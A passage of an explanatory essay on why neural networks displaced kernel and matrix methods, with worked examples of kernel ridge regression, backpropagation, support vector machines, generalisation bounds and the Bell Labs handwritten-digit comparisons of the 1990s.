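# Why neural networks displaced kernel and matrix methods for learning from large datasets

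## Learning from data, and the two kinds of guarantee

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that work out a rule from examples. To sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer supplies thousands of labelled photographs and an algorithm that fits a prediction function to them. Two families of such algorithms have competed since the 1980s. Kernel methods compare a new case with the stored examples, while neural networks pass it through layers of adjustable weights. Kernel methods, above all the support vector machine, were ahead around 2000 and had mathematical proofs behind them. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, they dominated the field until the neural network AlexNet won an annual image-recognition competition in 2012. Within a few years, neural networks had taken over wherever data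 were plentiful, although nobody could prove that training them would work.

### Examples, loss and error

A training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with its recorded output y. The sample size n is the number of training examples. A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the prediction. For labels, the 0–1 loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss over the training examples is called the empirical risk, or training error. The user cares about the error on new data, which is the average loss over all the cases that might turn up. Nobody can compute this exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples held back from training.

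Theorists connect the two errors by assuming that the training examples come independently from the same source as the future cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that handwritten digits from many writers fit this assumption well enough. Drug discovery data do not, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. Some error is also unavoidable. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that uses only height will be wrong at least 40% of the time at that height.

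Overfitting means predicting well on the training examples and badly on new ones. *Learning Theory from First Principles* (Bach, 2025) illustrates this with polynomials of degree 0 to 14, fitted to twenty noisy points around a parabola. As the degree rises, the training error falls, but the error on new data falls at first and then climbs because the more flexible curves start to fit the noise.

### Kernel ridge regression on three points

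A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two examples are and equals their inner product in some feature space, where the coordinates are quantities computed from the input. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For example, one kernel squares the ordinary inner product. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), the inner product is 5, so the kernel is 25. We get the same result if we expand each input into three features (the two squared coordinates and √2 times their product) and take the inner product of the expanded versions. The kernel saves little work here, but the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), has a feature space with infinitely many dimensions, so we can't write out all the features and have to use the kernel formula instead.

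Kernel ridge regression looks for the function f with the smallest total of two things: the squared errors on the training examples, and a penalty λ‖f‖². The norm ‖f‖ grows as f becomes less smooth, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains, so λ sets the price of a complicated function. The search covers an infinite-dimensional space, but it collapses to n numbers. Any component of f at right angles, in feature space, to all the training examples changes none of the training predictions and only adds to the penalty, so the best f has no such component. What remains is a weighted sum of similarities:

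f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the kernel matrix, the n-by-n table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and I is the identity matrix. The solution is unique, by a theorem in *Make the most of what you have* (2025). (Bach writes nλ where this formula has λ, because he averages the squared errors instead of adding them.)

Three points are few enough to do by hand. Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2, the outputs 0, 1 and 0, and λ = 0.1. The Gaussian kernel gives this kernel matrix:

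| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.1353 |
| x = 1 | 0.6065 | 1 | 0.6065 |
| x = 2 | 0.1353 | 0.6065 | 1 |

The data are symmetric about x = 1, so the two outer coefficients must be equal. Call them p and the middle one q. Adding λ to the diagonal leaves two equations:

1.2353 p + 0.6065 q = 0

1.2130 p + 1.1 q = 1

The first equation gives p = −0.491 q. Substituting this into the second gives q ≈ 1.98 and p ≈ −0.97. The fitted function is f(x) = −0.97 k(x, 0) + 1.98 k(x, 1) − 0.97 k(x, 2). The penalty makes it predict 0.80 at x = 1, where the recorded value is 1. At x = 0.5, where there was no example, it predicts 0.57. With λ = 0, the coefficients would be larger in magnitude, with q ≈ 2.84 and p ≈ −1.52, and the curve would fit all three points exactly, including their noise.

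### One training step in a two-layer network

A two-layer network with m hidden units predicts f(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼx + bⱼ), where each term is one hidden unit. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, most often max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inner weights wⱼ and bⱼ stayed fixed, this would be a linear model on m fixed features. Training changes them, so the features adapt to the data. This is feature learning, which kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel cannot do.

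For example, a network with two hidden units and no b terms might have w₁ = 0.5 and v₁ = 0.8 for the first unit, and w₂ = −0.4 and v₂ = 0.3 for the second. On the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the first unit outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0, so the network predicts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the squared loss is 0.36.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The derivative for v₁ is −1.2 times the unit's output, 0.5, which gives −0.6. The derivative for w₁ is −1.2 times v₁ times the input, which gives −0.96. Every weight's derivative reuses the −1.2, and in a deep network each layer reuses the results of the layer above it. One backward pass therefore yields all the derivatives with a small multiple of the computation needed for a prediction.

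The update multiplies each weight's derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, v₁ becomes 0.83 and w₁ becomes 0.548. The prediction rises to 0.455 and the loss falls to 0.297. The second unit's weights do not change, because its output was zero and a small change in w₂ would leave it at zero.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on one example or a small batch drawn at random. The time per step does not depend on n, which is central to the argument for SGD in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016).

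### Convex and non-convex problems

Both training problems amount to moving downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. A single example, x = 1, y = 1, is enough to show the difference. Kernel ridge regression then has one coefficient, a, and minimises (1 − a)² + 0.1a². Plotted against a, this loss is a bowl with its lowest point at a ≈ 0.91, and moving downhill from any starting point leads there. The loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve, so every local minimum is a global minimum. With n examples, the loss is the same kind of bowl in n dimensions.

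For a network with one hidden unit and v fixed at 1, the loss is (1 − max(0, w))². The loss stays at 1 for all w below 0, falls to zero at w = 1, and then rises again. Gradient descent started at w = −0.4 never moves because the slope there is zero, even though w = 1 is a perfect solution. This problem is non-convex. For real networks with millions of weights, Bach writes that theory generally guarantees only that gradient descent will reach a point where the gradient is small. That point could be the global minimum, a worse local minimum, or a plateau.

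Bach ran SGD from twenty random starting points on a one-dimensional problem that five hidden units can fit perfectly. With five units, no run reached a small error. With twenty units most runs did, and with a hundred all of them did. Training the wider network is still a non-convex problem with no general proof of success, but it worked in these runs. Training feasibility, in this sense, depends on what hardware and algorithms achieve in practice.

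### Computational and statistical guarantees

A computational guarantee is a proof that the training algorithm reaches the best solution, or comes close to it, within a stated time. Ridge regression has one because solving n linear equations takes a known number of operations. Iterative methods on convex problems also have such guarantees. For least squares, Bach shows that t steps of gradient descent, with a suitable step size, shrink the gap between the loss and its minimum by a factor of at least exp(2t/κ), where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. If κ is 100, closing 99.9% of the gap takes at most about 350 steps.

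A statistical guarantee is a proof about error on new data. The weakest common form is consistency, which means that the error approaches the best achievable as the number of training examples, n, grows without limit. (Some writers mean the best achievable within the method's own class of functions.) Consistency does not specify how fast the error falls. A method is universally consistent if it is consistent whatever the source of the data. In 1977 Charles Stone gave the first proof that such a method exists. He showed that nearest-neighbour voting, which gives a new case the majority label among the k closest training examples, is universally consistent if k grows with n but more slowly than n.

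A generalisation bound holds for a finite number of training examples, n. In the simplest case, a learner picks one of M rules fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error rate lies within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) of its training error. For a thousand rules and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.23 with 100 examples and 0.023 with 10,000. Even a linear model has infinitely many possible settings, so this bound is useless for it. Theorists replace M with a measure of flexibility. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes one such measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way.

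The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over a given class of problems. The rate depends on the class, and there is none for the class of all problems. Bach proves that for any method and any number of examples n, some problem exists on which the method does no better than guessing. If the class contains only functions of d inputs with bounded slope, the best possible error falls roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving the error then takes twice as many examples when d is 1 and about a thousand times as many when d is 10. Neither kernels nor networks can beat this rate without further assumptions.

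A method can have one kind of guarantee without the other. Nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1 needs no training and has zero training error, so computation is no obstacle. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a problem in which the label is +1 with probability 0.9 whatever the input. Always predicting +1 is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the nearest label is wrong about 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), no matter how many examples there are.

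Choosing the best few variables out of many is the opposite case. If only k of d variables matter, searching all subsets of size k achieves an error proportional to k log(d)/n, which is very good, but Bach notes that no provably efficient algorithm for it is known. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten variables from a hundred. Neural networks are closer to this case. Bach gives them a faster rate than kernel methods when the output depends on only a few directions in the input space, provided the optimisation problem is solved correctly. That may not happen, because training can get stuck on a plateau like the one at w < 0.

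The error on new data includes a sampling error, usually of order 1/√n or 1/n, that no optimiser can remove. Bach advises stopping once the optimisation error is about that size. A proof that training reaches the exact minimum is therefore somewhat less useful than it sounds, provided that a method without such a proof gets close enough.

### Matrix-based estimators

Kernel ridge regression is one of the matrix-based estimators, which learn by inverting, decomposing or completing a large matrix built from the data. Least squares, the oldest, fits a linear function by solving a system of equations. Principal component analysis decomposes the covariance matrix to find the few directions along which the data vary most. Its optimisation problem is not convex, but standard algorithms solve it reliably, so convexity is a common route to a computational guarantee but not the only one. Gaussian process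 regression starts from a probability distribution over functions. It makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression when λ is the variance of the noise, and it also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Matrix completion fills the gaps in a partly observed table, such as viewers' ratings of films, by assuming that a few hidden factors explain the whole table.

### The historical question

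By the 2000s, many kernel and matrix methods had guarantees for both optimisation and generalisation. Neural networks displaced them even though neither guarantee covered networks as people actually trained them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still says that networks optimise and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

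There are four possible explanations. The first is that datasets grew too large for the kernel matrix, which has n² entries for n training examples. If this were the full explanation, a kernel method with enough computing power, or a good enough approximation, should match a network trained on the same data. The second is that learned features give more accurate predictions than fixed ones, even with unlimited computing power. The third is that graphics processors made network training fast, though they also multiply kernel matrices quickly. The fourth is fashion; after networks had a few conspicuous successes, researchers and funding moved to them, and the older methods stopped improving because they got too little attention.

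## Kernel machines win the argument with proofs, 1986 to 2007

Researchers first became enthusiastic about neural networks long before AlexNet. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation with an example that convinced many researchers. Hinton recalls in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that Paul Werbos had probably published the first proper version of the method in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams had tried it in 1981, but it worked poorly on their first problem and they dropped it until 1985.

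Backpropagation appealed partly because it answered an old objection. The perceptron, a linear classifier from the 1950s, cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, because no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the dominant account is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on such limits discouraged work on perceptrons and on networks with more layers. Pragmatic researchers added the XOR to the inputs as an extra feature and kept using linear methods. A network trained by backpropagation could find that feature itself, if the training worked.

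### Training a three-node network

Backpropagation was slow in practice, and in 1988 Blum and Rivest, two computer scientists at MIT, asked whether a better training algorithm could exist. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, they studied nearly the smallest network that is more than a linear classifier. It has d inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds reproduce all the labels in a given set of examples.

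NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. If such an algorithm solved any one NP-complete problem, it could be adapted to solve them all in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

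The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Set splitting starts with some elements and a list of groups of them, and asks whether one can divide the elements into two parts so that no group falls entirely in one part. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Blum and Rivest build these examples:

- the origin, 000, labelled +
- one point for each element, 100, 010 and 001, labelled −
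- one point for each group, 110 and 011, labelled +

Each hidden node defines a plane through this space. Suppose the output node gives + only when both hidden nodes do. Each negative point must then lie beyond at least one plane, and every positive point must lie on the origin's side of both. If a plane cuts off both 100 and 010 from the origin, it also cuts off their sum, 110, which is a positive point. The elements cut off by a single plane therefore never include a whole group, so the two planes give a valid split of the elements. In this example, the split is {2} and {1, 3}. The first plane can use the weights (3, −1, 3) and the second (−1, 3, −1), each cutting off the points whose total is below −½. Six further examples in three extra dimensions rule out other ways of combining the planes. A fast training algorithm would therefore also solve set splitting quickly.

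An earlier result by Stephen Judd was broader in one respect, because it showed that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. But Judd's networks were irregular, and the number of hidden nodes grew with the number of inputs, so simpler networks might still have been easier to train. Blum and Rivest showed that training is NP-complete even for some simple networks with threshold nodes.

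Their proof was for threshold functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so it did not cover the smooth functions that backpropagation needs. In the 1990s other theorists extended the hardness result to a three-node network with continuous, piecewise-linear hidden units, and to sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions) under restrictions on accuracy and output weights. For some contrived sigmoid-like functions, though, fitting the data is trivial. Much later, *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* showed that the general problem, in which the network, the data and an error threshold are all given, is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect ER, the class of problems that can be reduced to this one, to be larger than NP. If it is, then even when good weights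 exist, there isn't always a short, quickly checkable proof that they do.

### What NP-hardness left open

These are worst-case theorems. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm solves every instance of it (assuming that P ≠ NP), but the instances in these proofs are puzzles rewritten as training data, and they have little in common with photographs or postal codes. The theorems also fix the network in advance. Blum and Rivest said that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy. A network with one hidden node per training example can fit any labels on distinct inputs, and a short calculation gives the weights. Bach's experiment with five and a hundred hidden units, described above, showed the same effect with SGD.

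A less noticed result in their paper points towards kernel methods. Consider a three-node network whose output node computes the XOR of the two hidden nodes. Training it is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a perceptron can fit any set of examples that this network can fit, provided its inputs also include all the products of pairs of the original inputs. Each hidden node outputs the sign of a linear function, and the XOR of two signs depends only on the sign of the product of the two functions. That product is quadratic, so it is linear in the original inputs and their pairwise products. Linear programming can find suitable coefficients in polynomial time. The drawbacks are that the perceptron needs about d²/2 inputs instead of d, and that the solution may not correspond to any three-node network.

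By 1988, proofs had shown that searching for two good features can be intractable and that using all the candidate features at once can be easy. But the number of candidates was a problem, since an image of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 inputs and about 1.1 billion products of up to four of them.

### The maximum-margin hyperplane

The solution came from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where Larry Jackel led a group that included the theorist Vladimir Vapnik, Isabelle Guyon, and Yann LeCun, who built neural networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces the work to Paris in 1989, when she benchmarked neural networks against kernel methods. She says the real invention came when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement an algorithm of Vapnik's, and she dates the addition of kernels to 1991. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) published the result, later known as the support vector machine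 (SVM), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*.

Let the labels be y = +1 or −1, and suppose that some hyperplane w·x + b = 0 separates the two classes. Usually many do. Boser and colleagues choose the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. The distance from a point x to the hyperplane is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the hyperplane where it was, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest examples have |w·x + b| = 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the smallest w:

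minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The objective is a bowl and the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex. To bring in kernels, we attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the Lagrangian:

½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ [yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1].

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. The derivative with respect to b gives Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Substituting both back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, called the dual:

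maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

At the solution, the multiplier αᵢ can be positive only for examples exactly on the margin, called support vectors, and is zero for all the others. Deleting the others and retraining would give the same hyperplane.

The inputs now enter only through inner products, so replacing each xᵢ·xⱼ with a kernel k(xᵢ, xⱼ) gives the maximum-margin hyperplane in the kernel's feature space without computing the features. The classifier is the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b.

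XOR makes a good test. Write false as −1 and true as +1, label the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as one class (y = +1) and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as the other (y = −1), and use the kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)². The kernel is 4 for two points in the same class and 0 for two points in different classes. By symmetry we can give all four examples the same multiplier α. The dual becomes 4α − 16α², which is largest at α = 1/8, and b is 0. The classifier is

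f(x) = ⅛ [2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)²] = x₁x₂.

The SVM has recovered the product feature that researchers had once added by hand.

Classes in real data often overlap, so no hyperplane satisfies the constraints. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik dealt with this in 1995 by letting each example violate its constraint by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0, with a penalty of C per unit of violation. The objective becomes ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, and the only change to the dual is an upper limit, αᵢ ≤ C. Examples that violate the margin also become support vectors. This soft-margin version is the one people went on to use.

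### The representer theorem

The dual has one unknown per training example, however many dimensions the feature space has. This is no accident of the margin. Suppose that a method chooses a function f from a kernel's function space by minimising a loss that depends on f only through its values at the n training inputs, plus a penalty that strictly increases with the norm ‖f‖. The representer theorem states that every minimiser has the form

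f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with one coefficient per training example.

The proof is the right-angle argument given above for kernel ridge regression, which never used the fact that the errors were squared.

What remains is to choose a = (a₁, …, aₙ) to minimise

Σ loss(yᵢ, (Ka)ᵢ) + λ aᵀKa,

where K is the kernel matrix and (Ka)ᵢ is the prediction for example i. (This uses the squared norm as the penalty.) For the 20-by-20 images and a polynomial kernel of degree 4, a direct approach would have about 1.1 billion coefficients. With 60,000 training images, the theorem reduces this to 60,000. For the Gaussian kernel, whose features are infinite in number, it turns a problem that no computer could store into one of the same size.

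The theorem alone does not make the problem convex, because the loss must also be convex. The number of unknowns, n, can also be large. The kernel matrix for those 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries, and the time and memory that exact kernel methods require later became their main practical difficulty.

### A global optimum in polynomial time

Training an SVM is a convex quadratic problem, so standard algorithms are guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the global optimum in polynomial time. The result doesn't depend on the starting point, so two people who train on the same data with the same settings get the same classifier.

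The main assumption is that the kernel is valid, meaning that it is an inner product in some feature space. Otherwise the kernel matrix can have negative eigenvalues and the training problem can become non-convex. One popular early kernel, tanh(a x·x′ + c), has the same form as a neural network's hidden unit and is not valid for many values of a and c. The guarantee also assumes that the kernel, its width and the penalty C are already fixed. Users chose these by trying several values and comparing the errors on held-out examples, with no proof that they had found the best.

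SVMs can be trained in polynomial time, but they solve a different problem from the one that Blum and Rivest proved hard for networks. If no hyperplane separates the classes, finding the one that makes the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow. The soft-margin SVM instead minimises the total size of the violations, Σ ξᵢ, which is convex, unlike the number of mistakes. Its advantage over backpropagation was that its features were fixed. Backpropagation also replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother loss, but its problem remains non-convex because its features change during training.

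By the early 2000s, theorists had shown that replacing the loss need not reduce accuracy when data is plentiful. With a Gaussian kernel and a penalty that weakens at a suitable rate as n grows, the soft-margin SVM is universally consistent.

### Margin bounds

A billion features would normally lead to overfitting. Hyperplanes in D dimensions have a VC dimension of D + 1, so a generalization bound based on it is useless unless there are far more examples than features. The Gaussian kernel has an infinite VC dimension, because some function in its space fits any labelling of any number of distinct points.

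Vapnik responded by controlling flexibility through something other than the number of features. His 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* set out structural risk minimisation, which arranges the candidate functions in nested classes of growing flexibility and picks the class that best balances training error against flexibility. Hyperplanes with a large margin form such a class, and their flexibility need not depend on D.

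The expected error of an SVM trained on n − 1 examples is at most the expected number of support vectors among n examples, divided by n. To see why, suppose we leave out each of the n examples in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. Removing an example that is not a support vector leaves the hyperplane unchanged, and the hyperplane classifies that example correctly, so mistakes can occur only on support vectors. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts that Vapnik and his collaborator Alexey Chervonenkis had used this kind of stability argument for the perceptron before they turned to the VC dimension.

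For a single yes-or-no classifier, the ratio of support vectors to training examples, which bounds the expected error, could be as low as 0.03 on real problems, even in a feature space of a billion dimensions. The bound is much weaker when classifiers are combined. A Bell Labs SVM for handwritten digits used ten classifiers, one for each digit, and stored about 25,000 of the 60,000 training images. This limits its expected error only to about 42%, although its measured error was 1.1%.

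A second type of bound uses the margin itself. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one source, that all of them lie within a distance R of the origin in feature space, and that the hyperplane passes through the origin. Fix a margin γ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most the sum of three terms:

- the fraction of training examples that are on the wrong side or closer than γ to the hyperplane
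- 2R/(γ√n)
- √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound does not depend on the number of features. If R is ten times γ, no training example falls inside the margin, and δ is 0.05, then the bound is about 21% for 10,000 examples and 2.1% for a million. Below 400 examples it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. For the Gaussian kernel R is always 1, so R/γ depends only on the margin, and the theory does not ensure that real data will have a large one. The bound therefore shows only that a large feature space will not ruin the SVM if the kernel suits the problem well enough to produce a wide margin.

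### Minimax rates for kernel ridge regression

The strongest statistical result came last. In 2007 Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved that kernel ridge regression learns at the minimax rate over certain classes of problems. They assume that:

- the examples are independent, and the kernel is bounded
- the noise in the outputs rarely takes extreme values
- the eigenvalues of the kernel fall at a known power rate, which limits how many directions in feature space matter
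- the true function belongs to the kernel's function space
- the user weakens the penalty λ at the right rate as n grows.

The rate takes a familiar form when the classes consist of functions of d inputs with s well-behaved derivatives. The best achievable squared error, beyond the part that noise makes unavoidable, falls as

n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

A simpler method shows where this rate comes from. It divides the input space into boxes of width h and fits a simple function in each. A function with s derivatives differs from its local approximation by about hˢ, which contributes about h²ˢ to the squared error. Each box holds about nhᵈ examples, so noise contributes about 1/(nhᵈ). Smaller boxes reduce the first contribution and increase the second. The two balance when h^(2s + d) = 1/n, which gives the rate above.

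For s = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is 4/104, or 1/26. Halving the squared error therefore takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data, so someone with a thousand examples would need 67 billion. Halving h⁴ requires shrinking each side of a box by only 16%, but in a hundred dimensions this reduces the box's volume by a factor of 2²⁵. Each smaller box also needs twice as many examples as before to halve the effect of the noise.

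This case falls outside the 2007 theorem, because functions with s derivatives form a kernel's function space only if s is greater than d/2, which here means more than fifty derivatives. The limit of 1/26 still applies to kernel ridge regression, as it does to every method, but the proof that kernel ridge regression attains it does not carry over directly. With s = 51 the theorem does apply, and halving the error takes just under four times as much data. In many dimensions, the guarantee therefore required very smooth functions, and for rougher functions the limit meant that every method would do badly.

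The worst-case rate was also a poor guide to results on real data. For images with 400 pixels and s = 2, it implies that halving the error would take 2¹⁰¹ times as many examples, yet an SVM and several networks learned to read digits with about 1% error from 60,000 examples. Images of digits fill very little of the 400-dimensional space. The Bell Labs group noted, in describing one of its classifiers, that shifting, tilting or thickening a character traces out a surface of only a few dimensions. A worst-case rate over all smooth functions does not account for this, so it could not show whether kernels or networks would exploit it better.

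### Handwritten digits at Bell Labs

The best early evidence on that question comes from Bell Labs, where both camps worked. Its researchers curated thousands of digit images from the United States Postal Service to train and test their networks, according to Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*. By 1995 they had a larger collection, and *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues including Vapnik, Guyon and Cortes, compared the group's classifiers on it.

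The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released training digits written by census workers and test digits written by high-school students. Competitors who got below 1% error on the census workers' digits did much worse on the students' digits. Structural risk minimisation depends on training and test cases coming from the same source, and NIST's did not. LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two sets into a new collection, MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network builders also used Vapnik's theory, to match the size of their networks to the data.

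Their LeNet networks were convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detector at every position in the image, so a stroke that moves a little still sets off the same detector. LeNet 5 has about 340,000 connections but only 60,000 free weights, because many connections share a weight. The times below are for a Sparc 10 workstation.

| Classifier | Test error | Seconds per digit | Days to train | Memory (MB) |
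|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.4% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.4% | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 0.1 | 7 | 0.49 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 14 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5, with distorted copies of the images | 0.9% | 0.04 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Soft-margin SVM | 1.1% | 2 | 10 | 11 |

The uncertainty in the error rates is about 0.1 percentage points, so the SVM and LeNet 4 were about equally accurate. A committee of three LeNet 4 networks had the lowest error rate, 0.7%. The SVM took half as long to train as LeNet 5. But it took about fifty times as long to classify a digit and needed over forty times the memory, because it compared each new image with thousands of stored ones.

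*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) updated the comparison. LeNet-5 now had an error rate of 0.95% when trained on the plain training set and 0.8% when 540,000 distorted images were added. SVMs had also improved. An ordinary SVM had an error rate of 1.4%, or 1.1% with a slightly different technique, and needed about 14 million multiply-add operations per digit. A variant by Bernhard Schölkopf, which retrains on shifted copies of the support vectors, got 1.0%, and a modified version matched LeNet-5's 0.8%, but the variant needed about twice as much computation as the ordinary SVM. Christopher Burges reduced the computation by compressing the set of support vectors. His version had an error rate of 1.1% with 650,000 operations per digit, only about 60% more than LeNet-5.

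By 1998, neither side had a clear lead in accuracy, and the gap in computation had narrowed sharply. But a general-purpose SVM clearly beat a general-purpose network, which should have worried the network camp. On images that had not been straightened, fully connected networks had error rates of 4.7% with one hidden layer of 300 units, 4.5% with one of 1,000, and about 3% with two hidden layers. The ordinary SVM's error rate was 1.4%, less than half the rate with two hidden layers. Like those networks, it had no built-in knowledge of images, and LeCun remarked that it would do just as well if someone shuffled the pixels in a fixed way. LeNet drew level with SVMs because its designers had built knowledge of images into it.

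That helps to explain why researchers working on all sorts of data preferred SVMs, since few problems came with an equivalent of the convolution. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton attributes this preference to SVMs working well, needing less expertise, giving repeatable results and having a much better theory. By the late 1990s, he says, most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation, although psychologists still used it for their models and companies used it for tasks such as detecting credit-card fraud.

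In 1995, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs predicted that the networks' advantage in speed and memory would become more striking as databases grew. A trained network takes the same amount of computation to run however many examples it was trained on, whereas an SVM usually accumulates support vectors as its training set grows, which makes it slower and larger.

### The 1995 bets

The fully connected network in the same paper's table had about 123,000 weights and only 60,000 training examples, so by the usual reasoning it should have overfitted badly. LeCun and colleagues called its low error "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed, without proof, that training passes through a phase in which all the weights are small and the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, and that its flexibility grows only gradually from there.

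In the same year Jackel and Vapnik made two bets about big networks trained with backpropagation. Hinton showed the written bets in his lecture and described their terms. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have theoretical conditions and bounds explaining why these networks work well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would still win if he worked out the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

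Each man lost the bet he had proposed. No such theory existed by 2000, and people were still using neural networks in 2005. Hinton's explanation is that the obstacles had been practical: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and poorly chosen initial weights made the gradients vanish in deep networks. He was not a neutral judge, since he had spent his career on these networks and gave this account after they had begun to win. He still recommended an SVM or a Gaussian process for noisy problems with few inputs and little structure.

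## Exact kernel methods meet large datasets, 1998 to 2010

Even with modest datasets, SVM users soon ran into the growing computational demands that the Bell Labs group had predicted in 1995. In 1998, Platt noted in *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines* that a computer with 128 megabytes of memory could not hold the kernel matrix for more than 4,000 examples.

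### The cost of the kernel matrix

An exact kernel method needs more memory and more computation for training and prediction as the sample size n grows. The kernel matrix has n² entries. Kernel ridge regression requires solving n linear equations, which takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations by the standard direct method. Each prediction compares the new case with every stored example that has a nonzero coefficient.

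The figures below assume 8 bytes per matrix entry. The 2005 machine is a desktop with 2 GB of memory that performs 5 billion operations per second. Today's machine is a single data-centre graphics processor with 140 GB of memory that performs 50 trillion operations per second. These are round numbers, and the times exclude any delay in fetching a matrix that doesn't fit in memory.

| Examples (n) | Kernel matrix | Fits in memory, 2005 | Fits in memory, today | Time to solve, 2005 | Time to solve, today |
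|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | yes | yes | 0.07 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 60,000 | 29 GB | no | yes | 4 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | no | no | 2.1 years | 1.9 hours |

Today's processor is 10,000 times as fast, but it can handle only about 22 times as many examples in the same time, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples and 22³ is roughly 10,000. The largest matrix that fits in memory used to cover about 16,000 examples and now covers about 130,000. For a million examples, memory is now a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

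Bell Labs trained a kernel method on the 60,000 MNIST digits in 1995, although by this estimate a desktop computer of 2005 could not have done so. SVMs are easier to train at this size than kernel ridge regression because many of their coefficients are zero and the solver never needs most of the kernel matrix.

### Training on two examples at a time

Vapnik's early method, chunking, solves the dual problem on a subset of the examples, drops those whose multipliers are zero, adds some others that violate the margin, and repeats. By the end the subset must contain every support vector, so it can also outgrow memory. In 1997 Edgar Osuna and colleagues at MIT proposed decomposition, which keeps the subset at a fixed size and solves for its multipliers while holding the others constant.

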